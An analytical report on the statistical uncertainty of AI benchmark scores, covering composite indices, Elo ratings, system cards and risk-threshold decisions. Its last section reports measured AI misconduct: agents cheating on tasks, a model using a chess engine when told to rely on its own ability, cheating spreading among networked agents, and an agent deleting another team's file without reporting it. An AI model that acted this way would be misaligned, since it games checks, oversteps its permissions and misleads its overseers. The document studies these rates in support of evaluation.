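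| Claim about the leading model | Lead needed, in index points |
|---|---|
| It would still lead on these tasks in the long run | 1.5 |
| It is better at similar tasks, if the two models' task scores have a correlation of 0.5 | 2.6 |
| It is better at similar tasks, without a paired comparison | 3.6 |
| The same, for the largest gap among ten models, with the Holm correction | 6.1 |

Because pairing can't remove attempt noise, no amount of similarity between two models would make a one-point lead significant under these assumptions.

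### What the ranking announcements can support

Several announcements rank models on gaps of about a point. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1 in June 2026, it named Claude Opus 4.8 the most intelligent available model, with 56 points to GPT-5.5's 55. It added that GPT-5.5 was within a point and cost little more than half as much per task. Later that summer, the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Claude Opus 5, with 61 points, "edged out" Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.

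Those versions used other evaluations and weights, so the thresholds for version 5.0.1 apply only roughly. Even so, a one-point lead is too small to rank two models unless the older versions were considerably more precise. Opus 5's two-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol might persist in a rerun on the same tasks, but it would support a claim beyond those tasks only if the two models' results were closely correlated.

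Headlines continued to emphasise rank in autumn 2026. On October 6 Artificial Analysis announced that Mistral Large 4 had made France home to the most intelligent model outside the US and China. In November it ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second and described Gemini 4 Neon's gain over Gemini 4 Carbon as small. A headline such as "#2" is hard to interpret without the gaps to first and third place, because a score change of a fraction of a point can move a model up or down a place.

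One November announcement reported that Meta's Muse Ember scored 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, at a third of the cost per task. Without a paired comparison, equal scores at this level are compatible with a true difference of about 3.5 points in either direction. The cost difference is large enough to matter even if Muse Ember is a few points worse.

Larger gaps are more informative. Claude Fable 5's four-point lead in June would exceed the unpaired threshold of 3.6 points, but not the stricter threshold for a comparison chosen after seeing the ranking. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 57 for that model on a later version of the index, against a median of 44 for comparable models. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a 13-point difference.

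### Ratings from pairwise judgments

In AA-Briefcase, agents produce deliverables such as spreadsheets, presentations and memos. These tasks often have no single correct answer, so Artificial Analysis partly relies on pairwise judgments. A language model compares two agents' submissions for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Artificial Analysis converts the judgments into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. In the basic version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, every agent has a rating R, and

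**probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))**

An agent rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their comparisons. The evaluator computes the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only differences between ratings affect the probabilities, so the evaluator has to fix one rating, and sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000.

AA-Briefcase now uses a variant called Crowd-BT, which accounts for judges' errors. If judges pick the weaker submission 10% of the time, an agent with the better submission in 64% of comparisons will win only 61%. The basic model would turn that 61% into a lead of about 79 points, while Crowd-BT recovers the full 100. Artificial Analysis reports that the change shifted the ratings but mostly preserved the ranking.

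The final rating combines analytical quality, presentation, and a pass-or-fail checklist of requirements. Judges compare submissions directly on analytical quality and presentation, and the evaluator creates artificial matches from the checklist results.

The uncertainty in a rating depends on what the evaluator treats as the sample. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1811 points and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1796, each with an interval of about ±10 points. It doesn't give the intervals' confidence level, but if they are 95% intervals, the 15-point lead is barely larger than the combined margin of about 14 points.

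Intervals this narrow probably reflect the number of comparisons rather than the number of tasks. In the basic model, a margin of 10 points against equally good opponents requires about 4,600 independent comparisons. But each agent has only 91 submissions, one per task, so a judge would have to compare each submission about 50 times. Like repeated attempts, these extra comparisons provide no information about other tasks, and they don't even show how the agent would do on a second attempt at the same tasks.

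Artificial Analysis states this limit explicitly for Code2Video-AA, a separate test in which models create short videos. The test's intervals reflect the sampling of comparisons, not variation across design briefs or repeated runs.

Treating each AA-Briefcase task as one win or loss gives a rough upper limit on the margin of error. For a 50% win rate over 91 independent tasks, that limit is 10.3 percentage points, or about 71 Elo points. The true margin is probably smaller because a submission can beat some opponents and lose to others on the same task. But even if it were half as large, a 15-point Elo lead would not show that Sonnet 5.5 is better than Opus 5.5 at similar work.

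The 91 tasks also come from only four scenarios, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Tasks in the same scenario share files and context, so an agent that misunderstands one may do badly on others. With about 23 tasks per scenario and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance is larger by a factor of

**1 + (23 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.2**

and the upper limit on the margin rises to about 127 Elo points.

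This uncertainty has little effect on the index. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%, so 133 Elo points change the index by one point. Even the margin of 127 Elo points is equivalent to only about 1 index point. Combining it with the margins from the other evaluations raises the total margin from 2.6 to 2.7.

For the same reason, AA-Briefcase does little to separate the leading models. The top 15 entries on its leaderboard span 158 Elo points, or 1.2 index points. How much an evaluation affects a ranking depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight.

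Judge bias can also exceed the printed intervals. Artificial Analysis draws each judge from a panel of three models by different companies, to limit favouritism toward a judge's own model family. If one judge still raised its family's win rate by 6 percentage points, the family's average win rate across the panel would rise by 2 points, or about 14 Elo points, which is more than the margin on most ratings.

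### Changing the grader

Language models also grade many of the open answers in the index, so a new grader can change a model's score even if its answers stay the same. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 4.1.1, which replaced three grading models with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.

The new grader may not account for the whole gain, because the update also corrected the tasks and grading of a customer-service test called 𝜏³-Banking. In version 4.1, the three regraded evaluations made up 30% of the index, so their scores would have to rise by an average of 9 points for regrading alone to add 2.7 points to the index. 𝜏³-Banking had a weight of 14%, so its score would have to rise by about 19 points to produce the same gain by itself.

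Changing the grader shifted scores unevenly, which can affect the ranking. Muse Spark gained at least 1.7 points relative to most of its competitors. The change was an improvement if the new grader agrees better with human judgment, which was Artificial Analysis' reason for choosing it.

Grading has changed several times since. Version 4.2 gave programs in a scientific coding test more time to run, because some correct code had failed only for being too slow. For version 5.0.1, the company regraded all models on CritPt after the benchmark's creators improved its grading. By early December the company listed version 5.0.2 of the index and Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has updated tests for the same 66 tasks.

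### Changing the evaluations

Replacing whole evaluations can have a larger effect. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported Artificial Analysis's finding that the model performed about as well on the index as GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 9, 2026, Artificial Analysis put Astra 6 points ahead. Between the two results, version 4.2 of the index added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy.

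Some forum users suspected that Artificial Analysis had changed the index because Astra's first result looked implausible. Artificial Analysis said it was bringing forward parts of version 5 to keep pace with new models, and that it wanted more private tasks to prevent gaming. The new version could be better under either explanation. But when an evaluator chooses tests after seeing how the leading models rank, the choice can favour the order the evaluator expected. The usual error formulas don't account for this because they assume that the tests were fixed in advance.

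Scores from different versions are also on different scales. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63 points. A month later, the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 in version 4.3 and was among the leading models. Scores fell because the evaluations became harder, so a chart of progress has to use scores from a single version.

Changing the weights alone can also change a model's index. Version 4.1 gave its four categories weights of 34%, 24%, 24% and 18%. Applying those weights to Mistral Large 4's current category scores, in the order of the table, would raise its index from 26.0 to about 27.2. No set of weights is correct for everyone, because someone who needs a programming agent and someone who needs a research assistant care about different categories.

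### What averaging gains and what it hides

There is a strong case for a composite index when one model is better on every benchmark. A model that leads by five points on each part also leads by five points on the index, where the lead is much easier to distinguish from noise. The index's margin of error is about 2.6 points, compared with 10 for either Terminal-Bench evaluation alone. Under the same assumptions, a single benchmark would need about 1,500 tasks, with one attempt at each, to be as precise. Averaging also limits the effect of one faulty benchmark. An error of 10 points on CritPt changes the index by only one point.

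The same averaging can hide large differences in models' strengths. A model that leads by 20 points on FrontierCode and trails by 20 on Terminal-Bench-Science would tie with its competitor if their other scores were equal, because both evaluations have a weight of 15%. The category scores would show the difference, but they have wider margins of error than the index.

Epoch AI found a gap of this kind when it tested models on tasks from its own work. The research group also publishes a composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with lower and upper confidence limits for each model's score. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on that index. But when Epoch AI graded their work by hand against the standard it expects of employees, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

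Whether a 17-point gap is significant depends on the number of tasks and how much the gap varies across them. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, eight tasks would be enough, but with a standard deviation of 30 points, it would take 15. The result would apply to work like Epoch AI's. A company with different work could find a smaller gap or the opposite order, and would learn more from a paired test on its own tasks than from a one-point difference on a general index.

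## Model system cards: what developers report about agent scores

The first scores for a new model usually come from its developer, in a launch announcement and a longer document called a system card or model card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes a model card as a structured overview of a model's design and evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Mythos blocks fewer requests and is directly accessible only to vetted users. The card covers benchmark scores, the model's responses to harmful requests, and its position relative to the risk thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy.

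Other people reuse these scores, mostly without being able to check them. Journalists repeat them within days, and rival developers copy them into their own tables, as Anthropic does for most of its competitors' scores. Outside evaluators also rely on them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, used 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied in its assessment of Mythos 5.1.

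Secondhand reports of agent scores tend to omit margins of error. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) repeats OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Suppose both models solve about half the tasks, with five attempts at each and an intraclass correlation of 0.6. The test would then need about 480 tasks for a 5.2-point gain to be statistically significant when generalizing to similar tasks, or about 145 if the two models' task scores had a correlation of 0.7. The cost difference is much less likely to be due to chance because it is so large.

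### Two kinds of standard error in one card

Anthropic's system card describes its coding tests in more detail than a launch announcement does. The table covers five of them, and its last column gives the source of the card's score for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's competing model.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts per task | Uncertainty reported | Source of the rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 15, or 10 for Mythos 5.1 | Standard error of 1.6 to 2 points | Public leaderboard, in OpenAI's scaffold |
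| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 10 or 12 | Standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points | A developer's card or a leaderboard |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | 5 | None | The benchmark's maker, which ran every model |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 5 | None | No rival score |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 5 | None | No rival score |

The first two benchmarks have almost the same number of tasks, yet the standard errors for one are about twice as large as for the other. Anthropic doesn't explain the Terminal-Bench 4.0 calculation, but the numbers give it away. Fable 5.1 succeeded on 55.8% of 990 attempts. If all 990 were independent, the standard error would be

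**√(0.558 × 0.442 / 990) = 1.6 points**

The same formula gives 1.6 points for the other two models with 990 attempts and 1.9 for Mythos 5.1, which made 660. These values match the published range, so Anthropic almost certainly pooled the attempts.

On Terminal-Bench-Science, pooling would give standard errors of only 1.6 to 1.9 points. Clustering by task, with an intraclass correlation of 0.4 to 0.5, would give the published 3.5 to 4.5 points. Anthropic therefore seems to have clustered on this benchmark, which is the right method for generalized accuracy, but pooled on the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 paper by the Anthropic researcher Miller, recommended clustering and warned against this kind of pooling.

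If the intraclass correlation is 0.6, the standard error of Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench 4.0 score would be about 1.0 point as an estimate of its average on these 66 tasks, and about 4.8 points as an estimate of its average on similar tasks. The published standard error of 1.6 points would then be too large for the 66 tasks and a third of what it should be for similar tasks.

The choice matters for the comparison between Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Opus 5, which scored 52.3%. The 3.5-point lead has these margins under the same assumption:

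| Calculation | 95% margin on the lead | Is 3.5 points significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt noise alone, for these 66 tasks | ±2.8 | Yes |
| All attempts treated as independent | ±4.4 | No |
| Paired by task, correlation of 0.8 | ±6.0 | No |

A rerun probably wouldn't reverse the order, although a reader who relies on the published standard errors would think it easily could. The lead is weak evidence about performance on other tasks. Miller also recommended paired comparisons, but for this pair Anthropic gives only the separate scores and standard errors.

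Larger gains are easier to distinguish from noise. Fable 5.1 beat its predecessor Fable 5 by 13.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just above the unpaired margin of 13.4 points for similar tasks. Its lead of 23.6 points over Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science is far above the margin of at most about 12.5 points.

Anthropic also used its error estimates sensibly when it compared its own score for Fable 5, 42.0%, with the 44.5% on the public leaderboard. It described the 2.5-point gap as within the noise, which is right because the margin for attempt noise on that difference is about 4 points.

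The summary table at the start of the card's capabilities chapter has no error bars, and Anthropic bolds the best score in each row. Opus 5's 0.4-point lead over Fable 5.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a difference of 6 successes in 1,500 attempts, therefore gets the same emphasis as Fable 5.1's 23.6-point lead on Terminal-Bench-Science.

### A paired test from one sentence

On FrontierSWE, where models often work for close to 20 hours on a task, Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Opus 5 scored 0.52. The benchmark has 34 tasks and Anthropic gives no standard errors, so the scores alone don't show whether the lead is significant. But Anthropic adds that Fable 5.1 led on 22 of the 33 tasks where every model had a scored result, so it must have beaten Opus 5 on at least those 22.

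That is enough for a sign test, which counts only which agent did better on each task. If the two models were equally good, each task would be like a coin flip, and one or the other would win at least 22 of 33 about 8% of the time. The evidence that Fable 5.1 is better is therefore suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% standard. It could be stronger, since Fable 5.1 may also have beaten Opus 5 on tasks where a third model came first.

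Anthropic also says Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate of outright failure on the same test, but this claim has much less support. Fable 5.1 failed outright in 5% of attempts, compared with 6% for Opus 5 and 8% for Fable 5. With 170 attempts per model, the difference between 5% and 6% is about two attempts.

### What an unlabelled error bar can mean

Many published charts have error bars but don't define them. Arawjo argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that developers who plot error bars nearly always show one standard error in each direction. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is about twice as long.

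The meaning of a gap between two error bars depends on whether the bars show 95% intervals or one standard error. Suppose two models have equal standard errors and their bars just touch. If the bars are 95% intervals, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, as Arawjo notes. If they show one standard error, it is about 0.16. Requiring that the bars not overlap is therefore too strict a test with 95% intervals and too lenient with standard errors. Neither p-value accounts for pairing, and doing so could make either difference more significant.

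Arawjo also quotes a label from Anthropic's recent charts: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Read literally, it describes this procedure:

1. For each task, take the agent's recorded attempts, for example five.
2. Draw five at random from those five, allowing repeats, and average them.
3. Do the same for every task and average the results into one score.
4. Repeat the whole process thousands of times and measure how much the score varies.

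Each resampled benchmark contains the same tasks, so the error bars include variation between attempts but not uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The method is reasonable for showing how much the score might change on a rerun.

The method also underestimates attempt noise when there are few attempts. On average, its estimate of the variance within a task is (N − 1)/N of the true value, where N is the number of attempts. The error bars are about 11% too short with five attempts and 29% too short with two, and they have zero length with one.

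For the invented agent that scored 65% on 89 tasks with five attempts at each, an unlabelled bar could be any of these:

| What the bootstrap redraws | One standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts within each task | ±1.3 points | ±2.5 points |
| Whole tasks | ±4.2 points | ±8.2 points |

All four error bars come from the same data, yet the longest is more than six times as long as the shortest. A useful label therefore has to give both the confidence level and the unit the evaluator resampled.

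Arawjo's criticism only partly fits the Fable 5.1 card. The figures for the two Terminal-Bench evaluations are standard errors, but Anthropic says so in the text. The card also has charts with 95% intervals, including one on the emotional tone of the model's replies in about 20,000 conversations per model on each of two products. With that much data, the margin on a rate of 1.5% is less than 0.2 points if the conversations are independent. Anthropic thus gives a 95% interval for a measurement with very little uncertainty, but not for scores on 66 or 70 tasks, where the uncertainty is large.

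Another chart shows 95% bootstrap intervals for an automated audit of the model's behaviour, with more than 4,100 investigations per model. Each scenario appears twice, and the chart's label doesn't specify whether the bootstrap resampled scenarios or single investigations. Resampling single investigations would make the intervals too narrow if the two investigations of a scenario tend to agree.

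Statistical tests are also rare in benchmark papers. Arawjo cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of 445 such papers used them. The review doesn't cover system cards, but developers who copy the usual format of those papers will often report averages alone.

### Comparing models from different companies

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. OpenAI had reported 75.1% for GPT-5.4. According to a summary by GitHub user hugobowne, Anthropic used Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline scaffold, and attempted each of the 89 tasks five times, while OpenAI used a specialised scaffold. The summary also gives both models' scores with version 2.1's corrected tasks and a four-hour time limit.

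The margins below assume five attempts per task for both models and an intraclass correlation of 0.6. They apply to similar tasks, without pairing.

| Scores compared | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's reported score | 82% | 75.1% | 6.9 | ±9.9 |
| Mythos Preview's score and GPT-5.4's baseline in the summary | 82% | 68.3% | 13.7 | ±10.3 |
| Version 2.1 corrections, four-hour limit | 92.1% | 75.3% | 16.8 | ±8.7 |

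The lead in the first row is not significant in an unpaired test. In a paired test, it would be significant if the correlation between the two models' task scores were above about 0.52. The correlation between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE was 0.42, and it may be much higher between two versions of one agent. A correlation above 0.52 is therefore quite plausible.

A reader can't work out the correlation from two averages. To see why, suppose each model made a single attempt at each task, with Mythos Preview solving 73 of the 89 and GPT-5.4 solving 67. Two very different sets of results fit these totals:

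| | Solved only by Mythos Preview | Solved only by GPT-5.4 | p-value in a sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible overlap | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Least possible overlap | 22 | 16 | 0.42 |

In the first case, GPT-5.4 solved no task that Mythos Preview failed, and the lead is significant. In the second, each model solved many tasks that the other failed, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Only task-level results can show which case is closer to the truth.

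The scaffolds add a different problem. When Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 under standard time limits, it did much worse in Terminus-2 than in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, so Mythos Preview's lead would probably have been larger than 6.9 points if both models had used Terminus-2. The four-hour row is the best evidence of the three, because slow scaffolds matter less there and the faulty tasks had been repaired. Mythos Preview's lead of 16.8 points in that row supports the claim that it was the better agent, which the two headline scores alone do not.

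According to the summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro has no score under the extended conditions because its earlier results could not be reproduced. Omitting the rival model's score is better than publishing one that nobody can confirm.

Mixing a developer's own results with leaderboard scores carries a similar risk. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5 were close to those on the public leaderboard, but its score for a later model, Sonnet 5.5, was not. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports 70.6%, while Snorkel AI's October list shows 61.8% ± 2.9. The 8.8-point gap is about twice what attempt noise would explain. Putting Anthropic's figure into the October list would move Sonnet 5.5 from second place to first, almost 6 points ahead of Opus 5.5.

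Despite these doubts, the new model clearly improved on its predecessor, Sonnet 5, which scored 10.3% in Anthropic's own tests. No plausible error could account for a rise of 60 points.

Two companies can also use the same benchmark name for different scoring rules. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests agents that operate a computer, the Anthropic card reports that Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when only fully completed tasks count. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra reports 72.6% in a passage on speed. Fable 5.1 leads by about 5 points if that figure includes partial credit, but Astra leads by about 31 if it counts only completed tasks.

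Google's cards place rival models in the same table as Google's own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), for instance, includes a column for Claude Sonnet 5 and refers readers to a separate web page for the methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports reasoning scores in its table to a tenth of a point, such as 40.2% and 72.1%, without margins of error. Readers who see only these tables cannot judge whether the columns are comparable.

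### When a few tasks inform a risk judgment

System cards also record whether a model may have crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards, such as the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing produced findings consistent with this.

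METR, an external tester, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, one of which was a dataset of rated arguments. It said it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. The word "consistent" is accurate, but findings from so few tests would be consistent with a wide range of capabilities.

METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on a single task, together with information from Anthropic. The task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a public competition in AI research. A task-clustered confidence interval can't be calculated from one task, because the formula divides by the number of tasks minus one, which is zero. Repeated attempts could precisely measure the model's advantage on this task, but not how much that advantage varies across tasks.

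METR instead expressed its uncertainty in words, which is reasonable for evidence that no standard error can summarise. It thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain, and referred readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information.

A low score on a small test is weak evidence that a capability is absent. If an agent fails all of five pass-or-fail tasks, the exact 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks reaches 52%. If it failed all of 38 tasks, the upper limit would be about 9%.

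METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5, hoping to find an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model did so well that METR concluded it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on an open-ended task.

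Suppose a developer would add safeguards if an agent could solve half of all tasks of a certain kind, and the agent solves 15 of 38 (39%). An agent with a true rate of exactly 50% would solve 15 or fewer about 13% of the time. The exact 95% interval would exclude 50% only if the agent solved 12 or fewer.

A 95% interval isn't necessarily the right standard for such a decision, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Unneeded safeguards inconvenience users, while a missed capability could cause serious harm. Safeguards are worthwhile when

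**probability of the capability > cost of unneeded safeguards / (cost of unneeded safeguards + cost of a missed capability)**

If missing the capability is ten times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, the developer should add them when there is more than a 9% chance (1/11) that the agent has the capability. With nothing else known about the agent, its 15 successes leave about a 9% chance that its true success rate is above 50%. A score 11 points below the threshold would therefore be a borderline case for adding safeguards. If missing the capability is 20 times as bad, the developer should clearly add them.

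Anthropic shows some caution in its judgments about biological and chemical weapons. It reports treating Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones, and says it reached the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5.

Some errors in agent tests also lower scores. On DeepSWE, Anthropic found that hidden tests written for one reference solution had failed programs that were equally valid or more rigorous. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 5.1 points more than Fable 5.1. The two have the same weights, so the gap most likely comes from Fable's extra safeguards. A score that is too low undersells a model in an advertisement, but in a risk assessment it can cause a capability to be missed. Anthropic therefore has good reason to use Mythos 5.1 for its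 assessment of overall risk.

A score above a threshold can also be ambiguous. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful could run a covert influence campaign. Its score fell in the range associated with the company's second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and measured success against simulated people. Both objections are fair, but a low score against simulated people would be equally inconclusive. An evaluator who discounts such a test only when the result is alarming will underestimate the risk on average.

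OpenAI sorts models into tiers such as High and Critical. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used for each tier from those run for information only, which helps readers identify the results that matter for a decision. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), Astra is in the High tier for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, is below it. Readers can't tell from these labels whether the two models are far apart or just on either side of the threshold.

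Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures in tests of the model's conduct does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Cost and other kinds of evidence

Developers have good reasons not to run more tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that evaluating that model on one version of its Intelligence Index cost $8,708. Each attempt at a FrontierSWE task takes close to 20 hours, so five attempts at each of the 34 tasks would take about 3,400 hours of agent time for one model. Writing tasks that are hard enough for the best models also takes skilled people, which is why METR could not quickly extend its set of 38 tasks.

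Developers also rarely base an important decision on one score. For Mythos 5.1, METR combined the 212 benchmark results with a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, background data on earlier models and a few supplementary tests of its own. When several independent sources agree, they can support a firmer conclusion than any single confidence interval would allow. But most of the information came from Anthropic, so an error in how the company tests its models could affect many of the 212 scores at once. Knowing the uncertainty of each result would help METR decide how much weight to give it.

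Cost limits how many tasks and attempts a developer can run, but not how it analyses the results. Anthropic had already paid for 990 attempts by each of three models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and clustering them by task would have taken one more line of code. Publishing each model's success rate on each of the 66 tasks would add little more than a page to the card and let anyone make a paired comparison. For private benchmarks, developers could identify tasks by number and keep their content secret.

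## Misconduct rates measured on a small number of scenarios

Developers and outside testers also measure how often agents cheat, deceive their users or sabotage their work. They write scenarios, tasks that give the agent an opportunity for misconduct, and count the attempts in which the agent takes it. A good scenario is hard to write because it needs a believable job, a tempting shortcut and a clear line between the shortcut and honest work. Repeating a finished scenario is easy, so these tests tend to have few scenarios and many attempts at each.

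Task clustering is especially important when misconduct is measured on few scenarios. Most agents fail at least sometimes on dozens of tasks in a coding benchmark, but an agent's entire misconduct rate can come from one scenario. Small changes to a scenario can also greatly change the measured rate. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its own ability to beat the best chess programs. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of "own ability" that called for the model's own thinking, it used the engine in none of five attempts. Chance can't plausibly explain that change. In a test with 25 scenarios, such an edit to one of them would move the average misconduct rate by 4 percentage points.

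The behaviour of other agents can affect misconduct rates as much as the wording does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 33% of agents cheated when the shared record of their teammates' work was empty, but 94% did after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Because cheating spreads within a network, a confidence interval for the network results should treat each network, not each agent, as an independent unit.

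### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon has 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

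In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of program files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If each scenario had exactly five attempts, there would be 125 attempts per model and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Several scores are not, so some scenarios probably have more than one variant. A single cheating attempt out of 125 would produce GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% is 0.3 percentage points higher, which is less than the effect of one such attempt.

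The tracker's front page lists the rates without intervals, but Gray Swan does publish intervals. Faisal reports one of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points. Treating 125 attempts as independent would give 1.8 points. Clustering by scenario would give 1.6 points if Opus 5.5 had cheated once in each of five scenarios, but about 4 points if it had cheated every time in one scenario and almost never elsewhere. The reported interval could therefore come from either method, so it doesn't show on its own whether uncertainty from the choice of scenarios is included. Gray Swan also publishes its data for each model and environment, which could show how widely the cheating is spread.

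### Which differences survive

The results in this example are invented but match the published averages. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in one of five attempts at one scenario and never in the other 24. Its rate would be 0.8%, and the standard error across scenarios would also be 0.8 points. If another model cheated in every attempt at one scenario and never in the rest, its rate would be 4%, with a standard error of 4 points. The standard error equals the rate whenever all the misconduct comes from one scenario.

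The table covers several pairs of models and assumes five attempts at each scenario and no pairing. It compares two extremes, one where a model is equally likely to cheat in every scenario and one where its cheating is concentrated in as few scenarios as possible. The margins are rough for rates this close to zero.

| Models compared | Difference, in points | 95% margin, cheating evenly spread | 95% margin, cheating concentrated |
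|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.3 | ±3.8 | ±8.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 3.9 | ±5.9 | ±13.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 7.2 | ±5.0 | ±11.0 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | ±12.2 | ±27.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) | 17.8 | ±7.0 | ±15.6 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.8 | ±9.7 | ±22.2 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly cheats more than Gemini 4 Neon in scenarios like these, regardless of how its cheating is distributed across scenarios. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Neon is significant depends on the distribution, and its lead over Fable 5.2 is not significant in either case.

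A paired comparison might distinguish some of the closer models, but it has little statistical power with so few cheating attempts. For a sign test to show a significant difference at the 5% level, one model would have to cheat more than the other in at least six scenarios and less in none. Scenarios from the same environment may also produce similar behaviour. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the margins of error would be about 28% wider.

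Faisal calls the intervals wide but the pattern clear. The pattern is clear for the large gaps between models, but less clear for the headline's comparison of companies. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 14.1%, in the middle of the 8.0% to 19.5% range for Google's Gemini 4 models.

A single judging error can also greatly change a low rate. If Gray Swan misclassified one honest attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra as cheating, the model's true count could be zero. Judging errors can make a rate too low as well. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats the cheating rates from its own evaluations as lower bounds because the automated monitor it uses may miss some cases.

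### What zero cases can rule out

The exact method for a benchmark score of 0% also works for misconduct. If an evaluator sees no cases in n independent attempts, the 95% interval for the misconduct rate runs from zero to

**upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.7 / n**

A better-known version, the rule of three, gives 3/n because it puts the whole 5% error on one side.

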